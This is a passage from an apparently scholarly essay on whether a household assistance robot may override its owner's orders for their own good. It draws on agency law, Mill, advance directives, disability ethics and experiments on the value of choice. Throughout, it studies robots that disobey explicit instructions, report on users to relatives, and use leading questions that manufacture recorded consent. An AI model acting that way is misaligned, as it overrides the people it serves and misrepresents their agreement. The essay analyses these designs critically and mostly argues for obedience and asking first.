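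Van Oosterum describes a case in which a predicted change of mind seems to matter more. Tom, a competent adult, is so upset about a disappointment, such as not getting a job, that he wants to kill himself, although he knows he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks Tom's friends would be justified in stopping him. That seems right, but mainly because the stakes are so high. If nobody stops Tom, he will never have the chance to change his mind, whereas the coffee drinker can order differently tomorrow.

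Hypothetical consent, the claim that the person would have agreed to the tea if asked, is weaker still. The person as they are now has just ordered coffee, which suggests they would have refused. The claim could instead be about a perfectly rational version of them, but then it adds nothing, because the 2017 robot already aims at whatever a person who never made mistakes would order. Every correct override would automatically have this kind of consent, so the consent can't be what makes any of them permissible.

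Hypothetical consent is still useful when the person can't be reached. Someone who tells the robot to keep a pan simmering and then goes out would presumably agree to the robot turning off the stove if the pan boils dry. But Groll points out that a doctor can't avoid paternalism by withholding information from Bob and operating before he has formed a view. Likewise, a robot that could have asked the person can't avoid paternalism by acting without asking.

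### Binding oneself in advance

A person can also give a robot permission in advance to ignore their later commands. The classic example is Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them, and tells the crew to ignore any order to release him. Dworkin thinks the crew have a fairly strong justification for refusing to untie him. Odysseus may say he has changed his mind, but he gave the original order to guard against that change.

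These "Ulysses contracts" exist in psychiatry. A psychiatric advance directive records what treatment someone wants if they later become unable to decide. In a self-binding directive, the person asks to be treated even if they object at the time. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) explains why this appeals to people with bipolar disorder. Compulsory treatment usually requires a risk of significant harm to health, but someone in a manic episode may spend a great deal of money well before reaching that point. While they are well, they can specify that they want to be admitted if, for example, their partner notices behaviour they have described.

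Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy*, imagine a man who knows from experience that lithium works for him and that he refuses all medication when manic. In his advance directive, he asks for a particular loved one to reason with him using his own words. If that fails and he is clearly manic, he wants to go to hospital before he becomes a danger to anyone. His later refusal doesn't cast doubt on the directive, because he wrote it expecting to refuse.

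Gloeckler and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions and give the Netherlands and Washington State as examples of places where the law can hold people to their own advance consent. German law binds clinicians to the person's wishes, while in the Australian state of Victoria an advance directive only guides treatment. *The Choice to Limit Choice* urges other American states to adopt rules like Washington's.

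Many people who have lived with bipolar disorder want to be able to bind themselves in advance. King's College London's *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions* describes an internet survey of this group, conducted with the charity Bipolar UK, in which 82% endorsed self-binding directives. Most of those who did explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. People who answer a charity's survey may not be typical, but the result counts against the idea that outsiders must be the ones who want to hold someone to an earlier decision.

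*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, a systematic review, lists serious objections to such directives, including the difficulty of assessing mental capacity, threats to the person's autonomy and the risk of causing harm. It calls for pilot projects with safeguards, including informed consent, help with drafting and independent review. A household robot would have none of these safeguards by default. It would probably record the permission, decide whether the conditions for using it had arisen, and act on it, without anyone checking any of these steps.

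### Monday's permission and Tuesday's order

Suppose that on Monday, after sleeping badly, the person tells the robot not to bring them coffee after four, even if they ask for it. At five on Tuesday they are tired and ask for coffee, which is the situation the rule was meant for. The robot reminds them of the rule, and they tell it to forget the rule.

The case for following Monday's instruction is that the person foresaw the withdrawal and decided what should happen. If a withdrawal always takes effect, nobody can use a robot to bind themselves, and people who struggle with temptation lose a useful way of running their own lives. If they locked the coffee in a box with a timer, no one would think the box had wronged them, so it seems odd if they can't use a robot for the same purpose.

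However, Monday's instruction was a prediction. Dworkin's essay quotes Mill's view that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgment holds when that judgment draws on actual experience, especially present experience, but not for irrevocable decisions about a distant future. Tuesday is only a day later, but by then the person knows things they didn't know on Monday, such as how tired they are and whether they have to drive that evening. The robot may be unable to tell whether they are giving in to a craving or have a good reason to make an exception.

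Appealing to the person on Wednesday morning, who will have to live with the bad night, does not break the tie. Nearly every choice has consequences for a later self. If that were enough to justify refusing the coffee, the robot could refuse it without Monday's permission.

Under American agency law, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, whatever the two agreed earlier, according to the American Law Institute. Some powers are irrevocable, but they exist to protect someone other than the principal, such as a lender who holds a power over the borrower's property as security. DeMott observes that agency law enforces people's changes of mind to a degree that other areas of law may not.

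The law allows advance instructions more readily when a person loses the capacity to decide. A written document can give an agent authority that begins or continues after the principal loses capacity. Groll explains that philosophers who write about dementia also treat competence as very important. Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald) gives priority to the considered values that someone had while competent over their later comforts. Rebecca Dresser would sometimes set an earlier directive aside if the patient now has a reasonably pleasant life, and Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still speak with authority about their own well-being. These views give little support to Monday's instruction, because someone who is tired and wants coffee hasn't lost the capacity to choose a drink.

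The robot should therefore normally follow Tuesday's order. But on Monday the person could have made changing their mind a little harder, for example by telling the robot to wait ten minutes before accepting a withdrawal. Cravings often pass, and someone with a good reason for wanting coffee would lose only ten minutes. With this delay, the robot would work much like the box with a timer, following a fixed rule the person chose without judging whether their reasons on Tuesday are good enough. If it refused because it predicted that Monday's instruction would be better for the person, it would be relying on its own estimate of their welfare, and the permission would do little to justify the refusal.

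### When the owner, the user and the carer are different people

So far, the same person has bought the robot, given the orders and drunk the coffee. The 2017 model also assumes a single person. But in the care-robot poll described earlier, the robot might belong to Emma or to someone else. Suppose her daughter bought it, and a nurse visits every day and tells it not to bring Emma alcohol.

Only Emma can consent to being overruled for her own good. Her daughter can decide some things as the owner, such as refusing to let the robot spend her money on whisky, but paying for it doesn't give her the power to consent on Emma's behalf. The nurse's professional knowledge is a good reason for Emma to listen, and it isn't consent either. (If Emma couldn't make the decision herself, someone else would have to make it for her, as Carl's surrogate does.)

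Emma could tell the robot to follow the nurse's instructions about medication and nothing else. In law, agents must follow instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. The nurse's authority would therefore come from Emma, who could take it back. The partner's job in a self-binding directive is similarly limited to noticing behaviour that the patient has already described.

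A rule of obedience protects Emma only if the designer treats her as the principal. If the designer treats her daughter as the principal, the same rule requires the robot to obey the daughter. The robot should also be open about whom it serves. A human agent who acts for both sides in a transaction must tell each about the other, and a robot that reports Emma's drinking to her daughter should at least tell Emma that it does.

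### What a human agent would have to do

A human agent resembles an assistance robot in some ways, because both are supposed to act for someone else's benefit. Yet section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* gives the agent a duty to comply with "all lawful instructions" from the principal, with no exception for instructions the agent thinks are unwise.

DeMott (2017), in *Corporate Officers as Agents*, applies this duty to company officers, who are agents of the company. An officer who deliberately disregards a directive from the board breaches the duty even if they sincerely believed they knew better and gained nothing from it, and they can be liable for any resulting loss. In an older case quoted in the treatise, a judge ruled that a motive connected with the principal's interest couldn't excuse a breach of instructions, "however honestly entertained, or however wisely adopted".

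Agents have a duty to make reasonable efforts to give the principal relevant information, so an agent who disagrees with an instruction should explain why it looks like a mistake. The agent can also resign. Agents should interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, so they can correct an obvious slip, but DeMott is clear that they have no discretion to ignore an unambiguous directive. By this standard, the robot should mention the lost sleep and then bring the coffee.

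The 2017 robot is more like a trustee, who manages property for someone and may have to act in their best interests without taking their orders. DeMott describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries act as substitutes for the people they serve. Most people who buy a household robot probably think they are getting an agent.

The comparison has limits. Agency law is strict partly because agents can commit their principals to contracts and debts, which a robot does not do by serving a cup of tea. But DeMott says that the requirements for agency also reflect concern for personal autonomy when one person represents another. That concern also applies to a robot that acts for someone all day.

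Some places allow a narrow exception. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* includes a section that lets an agent disobey when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate. That would cover a robot that intervenes when a pan has boiled dry while its owner is out, but not one that overrides a request for coffee, because the person is in the room and can be consulted.

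### Asking first

The robot could ask, "It's after five and this will probably keep you awake. Coffee or tea?" The 2017 model does not include this option, although asking often scores well even by the robot's own measure.

In the coffee example, asking for a perfectly reliable answer was worthwhile if the burden on the person, in time and irritation, was less than 0.46. Real answers are less reliable. If an answer is right with probability q, independently of the first order, a robot that follows it achieves an average value of 2q, minus the burden of asking, compared with 1.54 for bringing tea at once. With 90% reliable answers, asking is worthwhile if the burden is less than about 0.26. If answers are less than about 77% reliable, asking isn't worthwhile even if it is no burden, because the robot already has a 77% chance of being right if it brings tea, and a less reliable answer wouldn't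 change which drink it should bring.

A robot that asks on these terms is only collecting better evidence. To respect the person's authority, it would have to treat the answer as final, which in this example would lower its payoff very little. Even if answers were no more reliable than the original orders, at 73%, a robot that asked and then obeyed would score 1.46 before any deduction for asking, compared with 1.54 for bringing tea without asking.

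That calculation assumes that a mistaken order doesn't make a mistaken answer more likely. The assumption is reasonable for slips, since someone who misspoke will probably correct themselves. But someone who orders coffee out of habit will probably say "coffee" again, and a robot that follows their answer will do no better than one that obeyed straight away. The person will still have heard about the lost sleep and chosen the coffee anyway, so they can't say that the robot kept anything from them.

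Asking doesn't help in an emergency, when the harm would happen before the person could answer. Asking too often can also make the answers less reliable. One question about coffee is useful, but the same question every afternoon is nagging, and people may start agreeing to tea just to make it stop. A human agent normally has to pass on information, but not if the principal doesn't want to hear that kind of information. Likewise, the person should be able to tell the robot to stop mentioning their sleep.

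The wording of the question matters too. Asking "Are you sure you want coffee, after how badly you slept last night?" makes it easier for the person to give in. In the example, 23 out of every 100 people who order coffee really prefer it. If a leading question persuades half of them to accept tea, about a dozen people will have agreed to a drink they like less, and the robot's records will show that they all consented. A designer who rewards the robot for getting agreement would be training it to ask leading questions.

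## Do people have a right to make mistakes, and what is it worth to them?

Suppose the robot is right that the person will sleep badly after coffee and regret it in the morning. They have never agreed to let the robot override them, and they order coffee even after it warns them. The objection that an override denies their right to make mistakes applies most directly here, where the mistake is real and nobody is confused about it.

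There are at least four grounds for a right to make mistakes. People usually know their own case best, they learn by getting things wrong, running their own lives is part of what makes those lives good, and some decisions are theirs to make. Mill's *On Liberty* doesn't separate several of these grounds. That does little harm when the person interfering doesn't know better, but it matters more when a robot does, because only some of the grounds still apply.

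### Which grounds survive a robot that knows better?

Mill thinks the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else. When the public interferes with someone's purely personal conduct, he expects it to interfere wrongly. But he is arguing against interference by law and public opinion, which rely on general assumptions about people. A household robot has months of one person's orders and perhaps a record of their sleep, so it may know better than they do how much a five o'clock coffee affects their sleep.

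The 2017 robot in the coffee example already allows for this reason for obeying, because it obeys whenever it trusts the order more than its own estimate. Mill presumes that the person's judgment will usually be better than the robot's, but this becomes less likely as the robot's model improves. The robot will probably improve more on some matters than others. It may learn a great deal about someone's sleep, while the person still knows more about things that leave no record, such as what kind of day they have had.

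Mill also compares judgment to a muscle, which develops only through use. Someone who drinks the coffee and lies awake learns something about themselves. If a robot brings tea instead, they avoid the bad night but don't learn this. The 2017 model can't represent this loss, because the person's error rate in it stays the same however many orders they give.

The argument that people learn from their mistakes still holds when the robot knows more than they do, because they haven't learned what it knows. But the lesson is less useful if the robot will always be there to catch the mistake, just as memorising the map is less useful to a driver with a reliable satnav. The person still needs the skill when they are away from the robot, such as when staying with friends, or when they face a decision it doesn't know about.

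The argument also covers only mistakes that people can recover from. It applies well to a bad night's sleep but not to falling through a bridge, from which people learn little. It weakens with repetition too, because someone who has already slept badly after coffee fifty times will probably learn nothing new from doing it again.

Mill's chapter on individuality is about the value of running one's own life. He writes that the way a person of reasonable sense and experience lays out their life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself. He also imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and he thinks replacing real men and women with them would be a considerable loss, however well the machines did the work.

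This objection applies even if the robot is right about everything, because it concerns who made the choice. But self-direction comes in degrees, and other values can outweigh it. Choosing one cup of coffee adds very little to a person's self-direction, so the objection counts heavily against a robot that manages someone's whole day and only slightly against one that swaps a single drink.

That leaves the idea that some decisions are a person's own to make. Groll's account of authority explains one version of it. Jeremy Waldron's "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) gives another, which doesn't depend on how anyone regards an order. In one of Waldron's examples, a lottery winner spends everything on racehorses and champagne and refuses to give anything to a deserving charity. We can consistently think that this is wrong and that nobody may stop it, because a right of this kind is a claim against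 interference by others and implies nothing about whether the act is good.

*Rights to Do Wrong*, Pomona College's class notes on Waldron's article, distinguishes the weak claim that there can be a right to do wrong from the strong claim that there must be one, given what rights are. Waldron supports the strong claim by arguing that rights protect choice in the important parts of life, and that a right covering only good or neutral choices would protect little that matters.

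Waldron is writing about moral wrongs, and ordering coffee at five isn't one, but the weak claim still applies. If a right against interference can protect a morally wrong choice, it can't lose its force just because a choice is unwise. The strong claim also applies fairly well, because a right to choose your own drinks that excluded bad choices would protect little more than the choices the robot already agreed with.

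*Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) argues that people can make significant choices and develop their characters without a right to do wrong, as long as their permitted options differ enough from one another. By the same reasoning, a person could still run their own life with a robot that refused only their worst orders. The paper attributes the persistent feeling that we have a right to do wrong to a principle of caution, according to which wrongly interfering is riskier than wrongly holding back.

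If Waldron is right, the person's claim doesn't depend on how good the robot's judgment is. But if the right is really a form of caution, it rests on the chance that whoever interferes is wrong, and a robot that was hardly ever wrong would have little reason for caution.

### Risk, dignity and unwise decisions

Mill limits his doctrine to people "in the maturity of their faculties". *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972) argues on behalf of some of the people this excludes, those with intellectual disabilities. (The title uses the term then current.) Perske ran an association for such people in Omaha and had travelled to Sweden and Denmark to see how services there treated them.

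In Stockholm, Perske found youth clubs whose disabled members had to learn to get to a clubroom in the city centre on their own. The club might take them to a part of the city they had never visited and expect them to get home alone, which meant asking strangers and finding the right bus. On some outings the leaders arranged to be "called away". In factories, he saw people with intellectual disabilities working at punch presses that could have crushed a hand. One foreman had a team of deaf workers on heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so he taught them to watch for it.

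Perske contrasts this with an American institution from which a ten-year-old boy had wandered off in freezing weather. The two who found him were teenage residents who had asked to join the search and had to wait while a staff member sought permission. Perske concludes that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

He argues partly that people who never face ordinary risks are badly prepared for a world that contains them. He also thinks that taking away all risk lowers people in the eyes of others. A robot could do this to Emma by refusing her order for a drink while a friend is visiting, because the friend would see that she is an adult whose own robot won't do as she asks.

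Perske asks only for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, and he repeatedly points out that the risks he saw were normal for anyone doing the same work. This suggests a rough test of whether the robot would carry out the same order for someone without a disability. A robot that serves late coffee to everyone in the house except the son with Down's syndrome fails this test. The test helps less with Emma, because her poor health raises the actual risk as well as other people's anxiety about it. Perske's evidence is a handful of scenes from a study trip, with no injury figures. It shows that some people could manage risks that others had assumed they couldn't, but not how often things went badly.

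The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* traces the self-determination movement and person-centred planning back to this idea, and describes both as giving people the chance to learn from successes and mistakes.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a related rule part of the law in England and Wales. Others must assume that an adult can make a decision until someone establishes that they can't, and may not treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. The test is whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up and communicate a choice. If an impairment of the mind or brain prevents any of these, others may decide in the person's best interests. Otherwise, the person may make the decision, even if it is foolish.

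The word "merely" means that unwise decisions can still raise doubts about someone's capacity. Under the official code of practice, repeated unwise decisions that expose someone to serious harm, or a single one that is badly out of character, may be a reason to look into their capacity, but they don't prove that the person lacks it. Capacity is also specific to the decision, so someone may be unable to manage their investments but able to choose a drink.

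The 2017 robot never has to establish that anything is wrong with the person, because an order that fits badly with its estimate of their preferences is enough to justify an override. A designer who wanted to follow the Act would have to give the robot separate evidence about the person's state, such as confusion about what day it is, and stop it from treating the order itself as evidence that something is wrong. The designer could check this by asking whether the robot would also have doubted the person's competence if they had ordered tea.

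The Act would assume that Emma can decide whether to drink. Someone might show that her addiction stops her from weighing the risks, but neither her doctor's disapproval nor her order for whisky would show that.

### Conly's case against

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) attacks the objections to paternalism that would still apply to a well-informed robot. Conly begins with the evidence that people reason badly in predictable ways, such as giving too little weight to the future and assuming that familiar risks apply mainly to other people. She thinks information and nudges often do too little to correct this, and that governments should sometimes take the bad option away. Her proposals include a ban on cigarettes, limits on portion sizes and compulsory saving for retirement.

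Conly's paternalism is weak, in that it leaves people's ends to them, but hard, in that it allows compulsion. Stopping the student who orders coffee to revise late would be an example. She accepts a restriction only if it serves ends that people actually have, it works, it does more good than harm, and there is no more efficient way of getting the same result. To the complaint that this is disrespectful, she answers that respecting people means treating them as they are, and that planning around mistakes everyone makes doesn't insult any particular person.

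This is probably the best philosophical support for the robot that brings tea. The coffee drinker wants to sleep well, has chosen a poor way to do it, and needs something stronger than advice.

One reply is that people's ends are rarely as clear as Conly's argument requires. Many smokers want a long life and also enjoy smoking, and deciding which of these counts as their end raises the same problem that Infante and colleagues found with purified preferences. Conly's argument is strongest for cigarettes because they do enormous harm and so many smokers wish they had never started. It is weaker for a late coffee, which does far less harm and which many people who drink one would choose again.

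Another reply is that lawmakers have the same biases as everyone else. Conly can fairly answer that they decide in advance and with expert advice, not while craving a cigarette. A similar answer applies to a robot, since it doesn't get tired. These answers address bias but not conflicts of interest, which both a legislature and a robot's manufacturer can have.

Followers of Mill will also object that Conly treats choosing mainly as a way of getting what we want, and so leaves out the value of running one's own life. She can reply that a ban on cigarettes still leaves people in control of almost all of their lives. That reply is much less convincing as a defense of a robot that reconsiders every order its owner gives.

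A ban is also public and applies to everyone, and voters can campaign to repeal it. A household robot overrides someone at home, after they have already made up their mind, so it is less accountable than a law. But a ban has to treat all smokers alike, including the few who have thought about it carefully and would rather smoke. A robot can in principle tell those few from the rest, so it can better allow for people's different ends.

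Whether a restriction does more good than harm, as Conly requires, also depends partly on how much people mind it, which is a factual question. If they would give up a lot to keep making a decision themselves, then taking it from them does them a lot of harm, even on Conly's view.

### What people give up to keep a decision

It is hard to measure how much people value the right to make their own mistakes, because they normally expect to choose better for themselves than anyone else would. An experiment has to remove this practical reason for keeping a decision and then test whether people still want to keep it.

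Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value the right to decide for its own sake, using pairs of people and two rounds of choices. In the first round, one person held the right to pick a project and choose how much costly effort to put into it. More effort gave the project a better chance of success. They could keep this right or hand it to their partner, and they stated the least effort from the partner they would accept in return. At that level of effort, they should have been indifferent between keeping the right and handing it over. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. In the second round, the same people valued those gambles with no decision attached.

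On average, people valued the gamble that came with handing over control about 17% more than the other, though the two would have been worth the same to them if they had cared only about the money. Most participants had therefore, to some degree, been turning down better gambles to stay in charge. But the decision also affected the partner's pay, so some of the 17% may reflect a liking for power over another person, which is not what the coffee drinker is defending.

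Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, removed that complication. Each participant previewed questions from a quiz they would take later and from a different quiz an anonymous partner would take, and estimated the chance that each question would be answered correctly. They then chose repeatedly between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly and one that paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly. People who wanted only to make the most money, given their own estimates, would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

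Because the comparison uses each person's own estimates, overconfidence can't explain the gap. In a 2012 version of the paper, which has slightly different figures, Owens and colleagues put the average premium at between $0.62 and $1.19, but the most common premium was zero. A little over a quarter of participants would pay to depend on themselves, and some would pay to avoid it. Giving participants more information about their partner made little difference, so the premium doesn't seem to be just a dislike of unknown odds. In another version of the experiment, participants saw the questions but never had to state any probabilities, and they bet on themselves significantly more often. People may be less willing to pay for control when the numbers make the cost obvious.

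Betting on one's own quiz answer isn't quite the same as choosing. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, came closest to measuring the value of choice alone, with 1,422 people online. They first had each person choose between two lotteries ten times, adjusting one of the prizes until the person liked both equally. Then they asked whether the person would pay to choose between those two lotteries or would let a stranger choose. Since the person had no reason to care which lottery they got, any payment was for being the one to choose.

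On average, people paid 5.0% of the expected value. The average hides a lot of disagreement:

| | Share of people | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose for themselves | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would not pay either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Paid to have the stranger choose | 27.1% | 9% |

The result held among the half of the sample whose choices were most consistent, who paid 5.6% on average. The effect was about half as large when the alternative to choosing was a coin toss instead of a stranger's choice. This suggests that people mind losing a choice to a device less than losing it to another person, though a coin toss is random and the robot would override them based on an estimate of what is good for them. Freundt and colleagues add that they can't separate a preference for choosing from a dislike of leaving the outcome to chance.

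The sums were small. Each lottery was worth less than about £1.35, so 5% comes to under seven pence. None of the experiments shows what someone would pay to keep control of their medical treatment, or whether the percentage would rise or fall at higher stakes.

In each experiment, people decided beforehand whether to keep a decision or hand it over. Nobody made a choice and then had it overridden. People would probably mind that more, and a designer would need to know how much more before turning any of these percentages into a penalty.

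The figures also don't measure whether people have a right to choose. Someone who would sell their vote for five dollars has as much right to vote as someone who wouldn't sell it at any price. Likewise, the people who paid Freundt and colleagues to let a stranger choose were using their right to choose when they handed the decision over. A robot that brought them all tea unasked would be taking the decision from them without having been given it, even though they had shown they were willing to give it away.

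The findings create a problem for a robot that infers preferences from behaviour. Owens and colleagues point out that losing money through mistaken beliefs clearly makes people worse off, while giving up money for the sake of control may not. The two look the same to an observer. If someone turns down the robot's suggestion of tea partly because they want to choose their own drink, a robot that scores only the drinks will treat the refusal as a mistake. It will then be more willing to overrule the people who care most about deciding for themselves.

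### Handing decisions to AI

Some of this reluctance extends to machines. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments, on hiring and forecasting, in which participants could delegate decisions to an AI system or to another person. Participants delegated too few decisions to either, even after learning that both performed better than they did. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to a person, so distrust of algorithms can't be the whole explanation for their reluctance.

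*Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied negotiations among several parties in which people could use an AI as an adviser or let it negotiate for them. Participants preferred the adviser, although they earned more when the AI negotiated for them. One who chose the adviser explained, "I still have full control". The paper suggests that the loss of control outweighed the financial gain, but it presents this as an after-the-fact interpretation that the experiment did not test.

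*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, using 45 scenarios from nine areas of life. Many were happy for an AI to do most of a task as long as they stayed involved or kept final authority. Respondents wanted less automation where they thought it would make the activity less fulfilling, and more where they trusted the AI or expected to save money. These answers are about imagined situations, but they count against the robot that brings tea, because it leaves the person with the work of ordering and takes away the final decision.

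### Who wants manual control of an assistive robot?

People who depend on a robot for everyday tasks have more at stake than volunteers in an economics laboratory. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a robotic arm mounted on a wheelchair. Over three weeks, some steered the arm manually and others supervised it while it worked on its own. By the end, both groups took about the same time to pick things up and put them down. The supervising group needed significantly less effort but wasn't correspondingly more satisfied.

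The study doesn't show that these users preferred manual control, since it was a small pilot and found only that automation didn't make them more satisfied. Another result bears on the argument from learning, because it suggests that automation takes away some of people's practice. The people who steered the arm themselves got markedly faster and used fewer commands as the weeks went on, while the supervising group mainly became more consistent.

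Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, had a robot arm feed pieces of fruit to ten people with impaired mobility. In the least automated version, the user decided whether the fork should enter the fruit straight or at an angle, how it should approach their mouth, and when. Other versions automated one of these three steps. Automation reduced the user's work but could introduce errors, and the participants showed no clear preference for it. Eight more people watched the robot on video. They seemed to lean towards the least automated version, especially when they expected certain errors to be common, but the differences were not statistically significant. With samples this small, the study could have missed a strong preference in either direction.

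Participants whose mobility was less limited expected more from the robot. This fits the trade-off that Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe. Manual control takes a lot of input, which is hard work for someone who operates a screen through a single switch. A robot that handles the details may increase that person's control over their life, because it leaves them more energy for whatever they wanted to eat or do. Kim's finding on effort is consistent with this, as is the survey of AI agents, in which people often wanted the machine to do most of the work.

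In every version of the feeding robot, the user could choose which fruit to eat, and the robot never substituted another fruit because it would be better for them. These studies are about control over how a robot carries out an order. People may well be relaxed about that and still care a great deal about whether the robot carries out the order at all. If so, the mixed results do little to support either overrides or the objection to them.

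One way to deal with such varied preferences is to let each person choose how much the robot helps. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, asked 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, to adjust a robotic arm's assistance until they were satisfied. All 17 settled on a level. The method deliberately doesn't specify what each person should optimise, so users who want more manual control than is efficient don't have to justify it, and the robot doesn't have to judge whether that preference is a mistake.

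### Help that nobody asked for

That approach assumes the user wanted a robot in the first place. Ghosh and colleagues describe María, an older woman who has had a stroke and now has trouble with her memory, sight and balance. She lives alone and has refused both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. She doesn't want it. If he imposes it anyway, its presence is paternalistic even before it disobeys an order, and so is each alert it sends without her consent.

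Ghosh and colleagues use the term "ableist paternalism" for help whose only justification is that the person is disabled. It includes unwanted assistance, treating adults like children, and dismissing their decisions on the assumption that they don't know what they want. The last of these is uncomfortably close to how the 2017 robot works. A designer who believed that disabled people make more mistakes would set a higher error rate for them, and the robot would overrule them more often than non-disabled people who gave identical orders.

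The prejudice can enter when a robot is designed, before anyone gives it an order. Ghosh and colleagues use Liz Jackson's term "disability dongle" for an impressive device that doesn't meet disabled people's needs because its designers misunderstood those needs. Their example is a wheelchair that climbs stairs, which does nothing about buildings without ramps. A robot that obeyed its owner's every order could still be a disability dongle.

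They also warn that a robot's methods can be paternalistic, as well as its goals. Someone may welcome a robot that encourages healthy eating but object strongly when it starts recording their routines or reporting their lapses. Overrides are only the most visible form of interference, so a user study that asked only about them would miss the other forms.

They still accept that good care sometimes means overriding a person's decision, as when carers step in to keep someone with dementia safe. They plan a checklist of questions to help designers notice and handle the trade-offs, rather than one rule for every case. They ask what should happen if María and Matthew can't agree, but don't answer. The Mental Capacity Act would at least put the burden of proof on Matthew. María may refuse the robot, even if refusing it is a mistake, unless someone can show that her stroke has left her unable to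 make this particular decision.

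## Can respect for autonomy be written into the reward?

Many people in the control experiments gave up money to make a choice themselves. A defender of the robot can accept that result and still argue that the robot should learn what people want, since the desire to decide for oneself is one more preference for it to learn.

The best-known version of this reply is in *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), which argues that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and a co-author of the 2017 theorem, expects such machines to understand that autonomy and competence are part of how people want to live. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he adds that this objective already covers autonomy, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces, just as parents eventually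 stop tying their child's.

The shoelace example is odd, since refusing to tie someone's shoelaces for their own good is itself an override. But the reply is partly right, because a robot that leaves out something people care about has the wrong model of them. Whether it can learn people's preference for autonomy depends on whether its reward function can represent that preference.

### Putting the order into the reward

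The reward that Milli and colleagues use does not take the human's order into account, so no choice of weights can describe someone who minds when the robot ignores an order. The robot could not learn this preference however long it observed that person. The preference is a missing feature, and in the simulations robots with missing features obeyed too little.

Russell's account of preferences is broad enough to avoid this problem, because he treats them as preferences between whole future lives, as if a person could watch two films of how their life might go and pick one. A film of the afternoon would include the person's order as well as the drink, so their preference could take both into account.

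The designer can repair the 2017 model by treating the order as part of the situation and subtracting an override penalty, c:

R′(s, o, a) = θ · φ(s, a) − c · [a ≠ o]

Here o is the order, and the bracket equals 1 if the robot's action differs from the order and 0 otherwise. In effect, each action gains a feature, "not what they asked for", with weight −c.

Suppose the robot goes on behaving exactly as it did before the designer added the penalty. It still gains Δ on average compared with obeying, but it now pays c for each override, and it overrides with probability 1 − O. Its net advantage is therefore:

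Δ − c(1 − O)

Obedience does better once c exceeds the average gain per override, Δ/(1 − O). In the coffee example, this threshold is 1.07, the robot's expected gain each time it swaps the coffee for tea.

After hearing the order, a robot that takes the penalty into account overrides it only if it expects to gain more than c by doing so. With c = 1.5, bringing tea would gain 1.07 but incur a penalty of 1.5, so the robot brings the coffee.

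| Penalty c | Net advantage if the robot behaves as before | Net advantage if it takes c into account | What it then brings when the person says "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | Tea |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | Tea |
| 1.5 | −0.13 | 0 | Coffee |

Theorem 1 still holds after this change to the reward. Obeying is still one of the robot's options and carries no penalty, so the best robot does no worse on average than an obedient one. The change does affect how much, and how often, the robot gains by disobeying.

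The coffee example has only one kind of override. When there are several kinds, obedience can beat a particular disobedient robot without being the best policy. Suppose a robot could make ten overrides, five that gain 0.4 each and five that gain 2 each. With a penalty of c = 1.5 per override, a robot that makes all ten scores 3 less than an obedient one. A robot that takes the penalty into account makes only the five large overrides and scores 2.5 more than the obedient one.

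Engineers already use thresholds like this. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method in which software helps someone steer a simulated vehicle. To leave the user in control, the software changes their input only when that input is worse than the best available action by more than a set margin.

The threshold protects people less as the robot grows more confident. With a penalty of c = 1.5, the robot overrides an order for coffee if, after hearing it, the robot is still more than 87.5% sure that the person prefers tea. Suppose they asked for tea yesterday. That raised the robot's estimate from 90% to 96%, and today's order for coffee lowers it only to 90%. Bringing tea now has an expected gain of 1.6, which exceeds the penalty, so the robot overrides an order it would have followed if the person hadn't asked for tea yesterday. Only a penalty of 2 or more would rule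 out the swap entirely, because the swap can gain at most 2.

### Should the penalty grow with the stakes?

Suppose the person now asks the robot to sign the lease on one of two flats, and both the stakes and β are ten times larger. The flat they would prefer is worth 20 to them, the other is worth 0, and β is 20 instead of 2. Because the stakes and β have grown together, the person still asks for the flat they prefer 73% of the time, and with the same starting estimate the robot is still 77% sure that they have picked the wrong one. But the expected gain from overruling them is now 10.7, so the penalty of 1.5 that let them choose their own drinks doesn't stop the robot from overruling their choice of home.

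That result depends on β growing with the stakes. If β stayed at 2, the noise formula implies that the person would pick the wrong flat about once in 22,000 tries, so the robot would sign the lease they asked for. Neither assumption seems right, because people take more care over a flat than over a drink but choose flats rarely and get little practice. In this example, the robot overrides if it thinks people pick the wrong flat more than about 11% of the time, which is a modest assumption.

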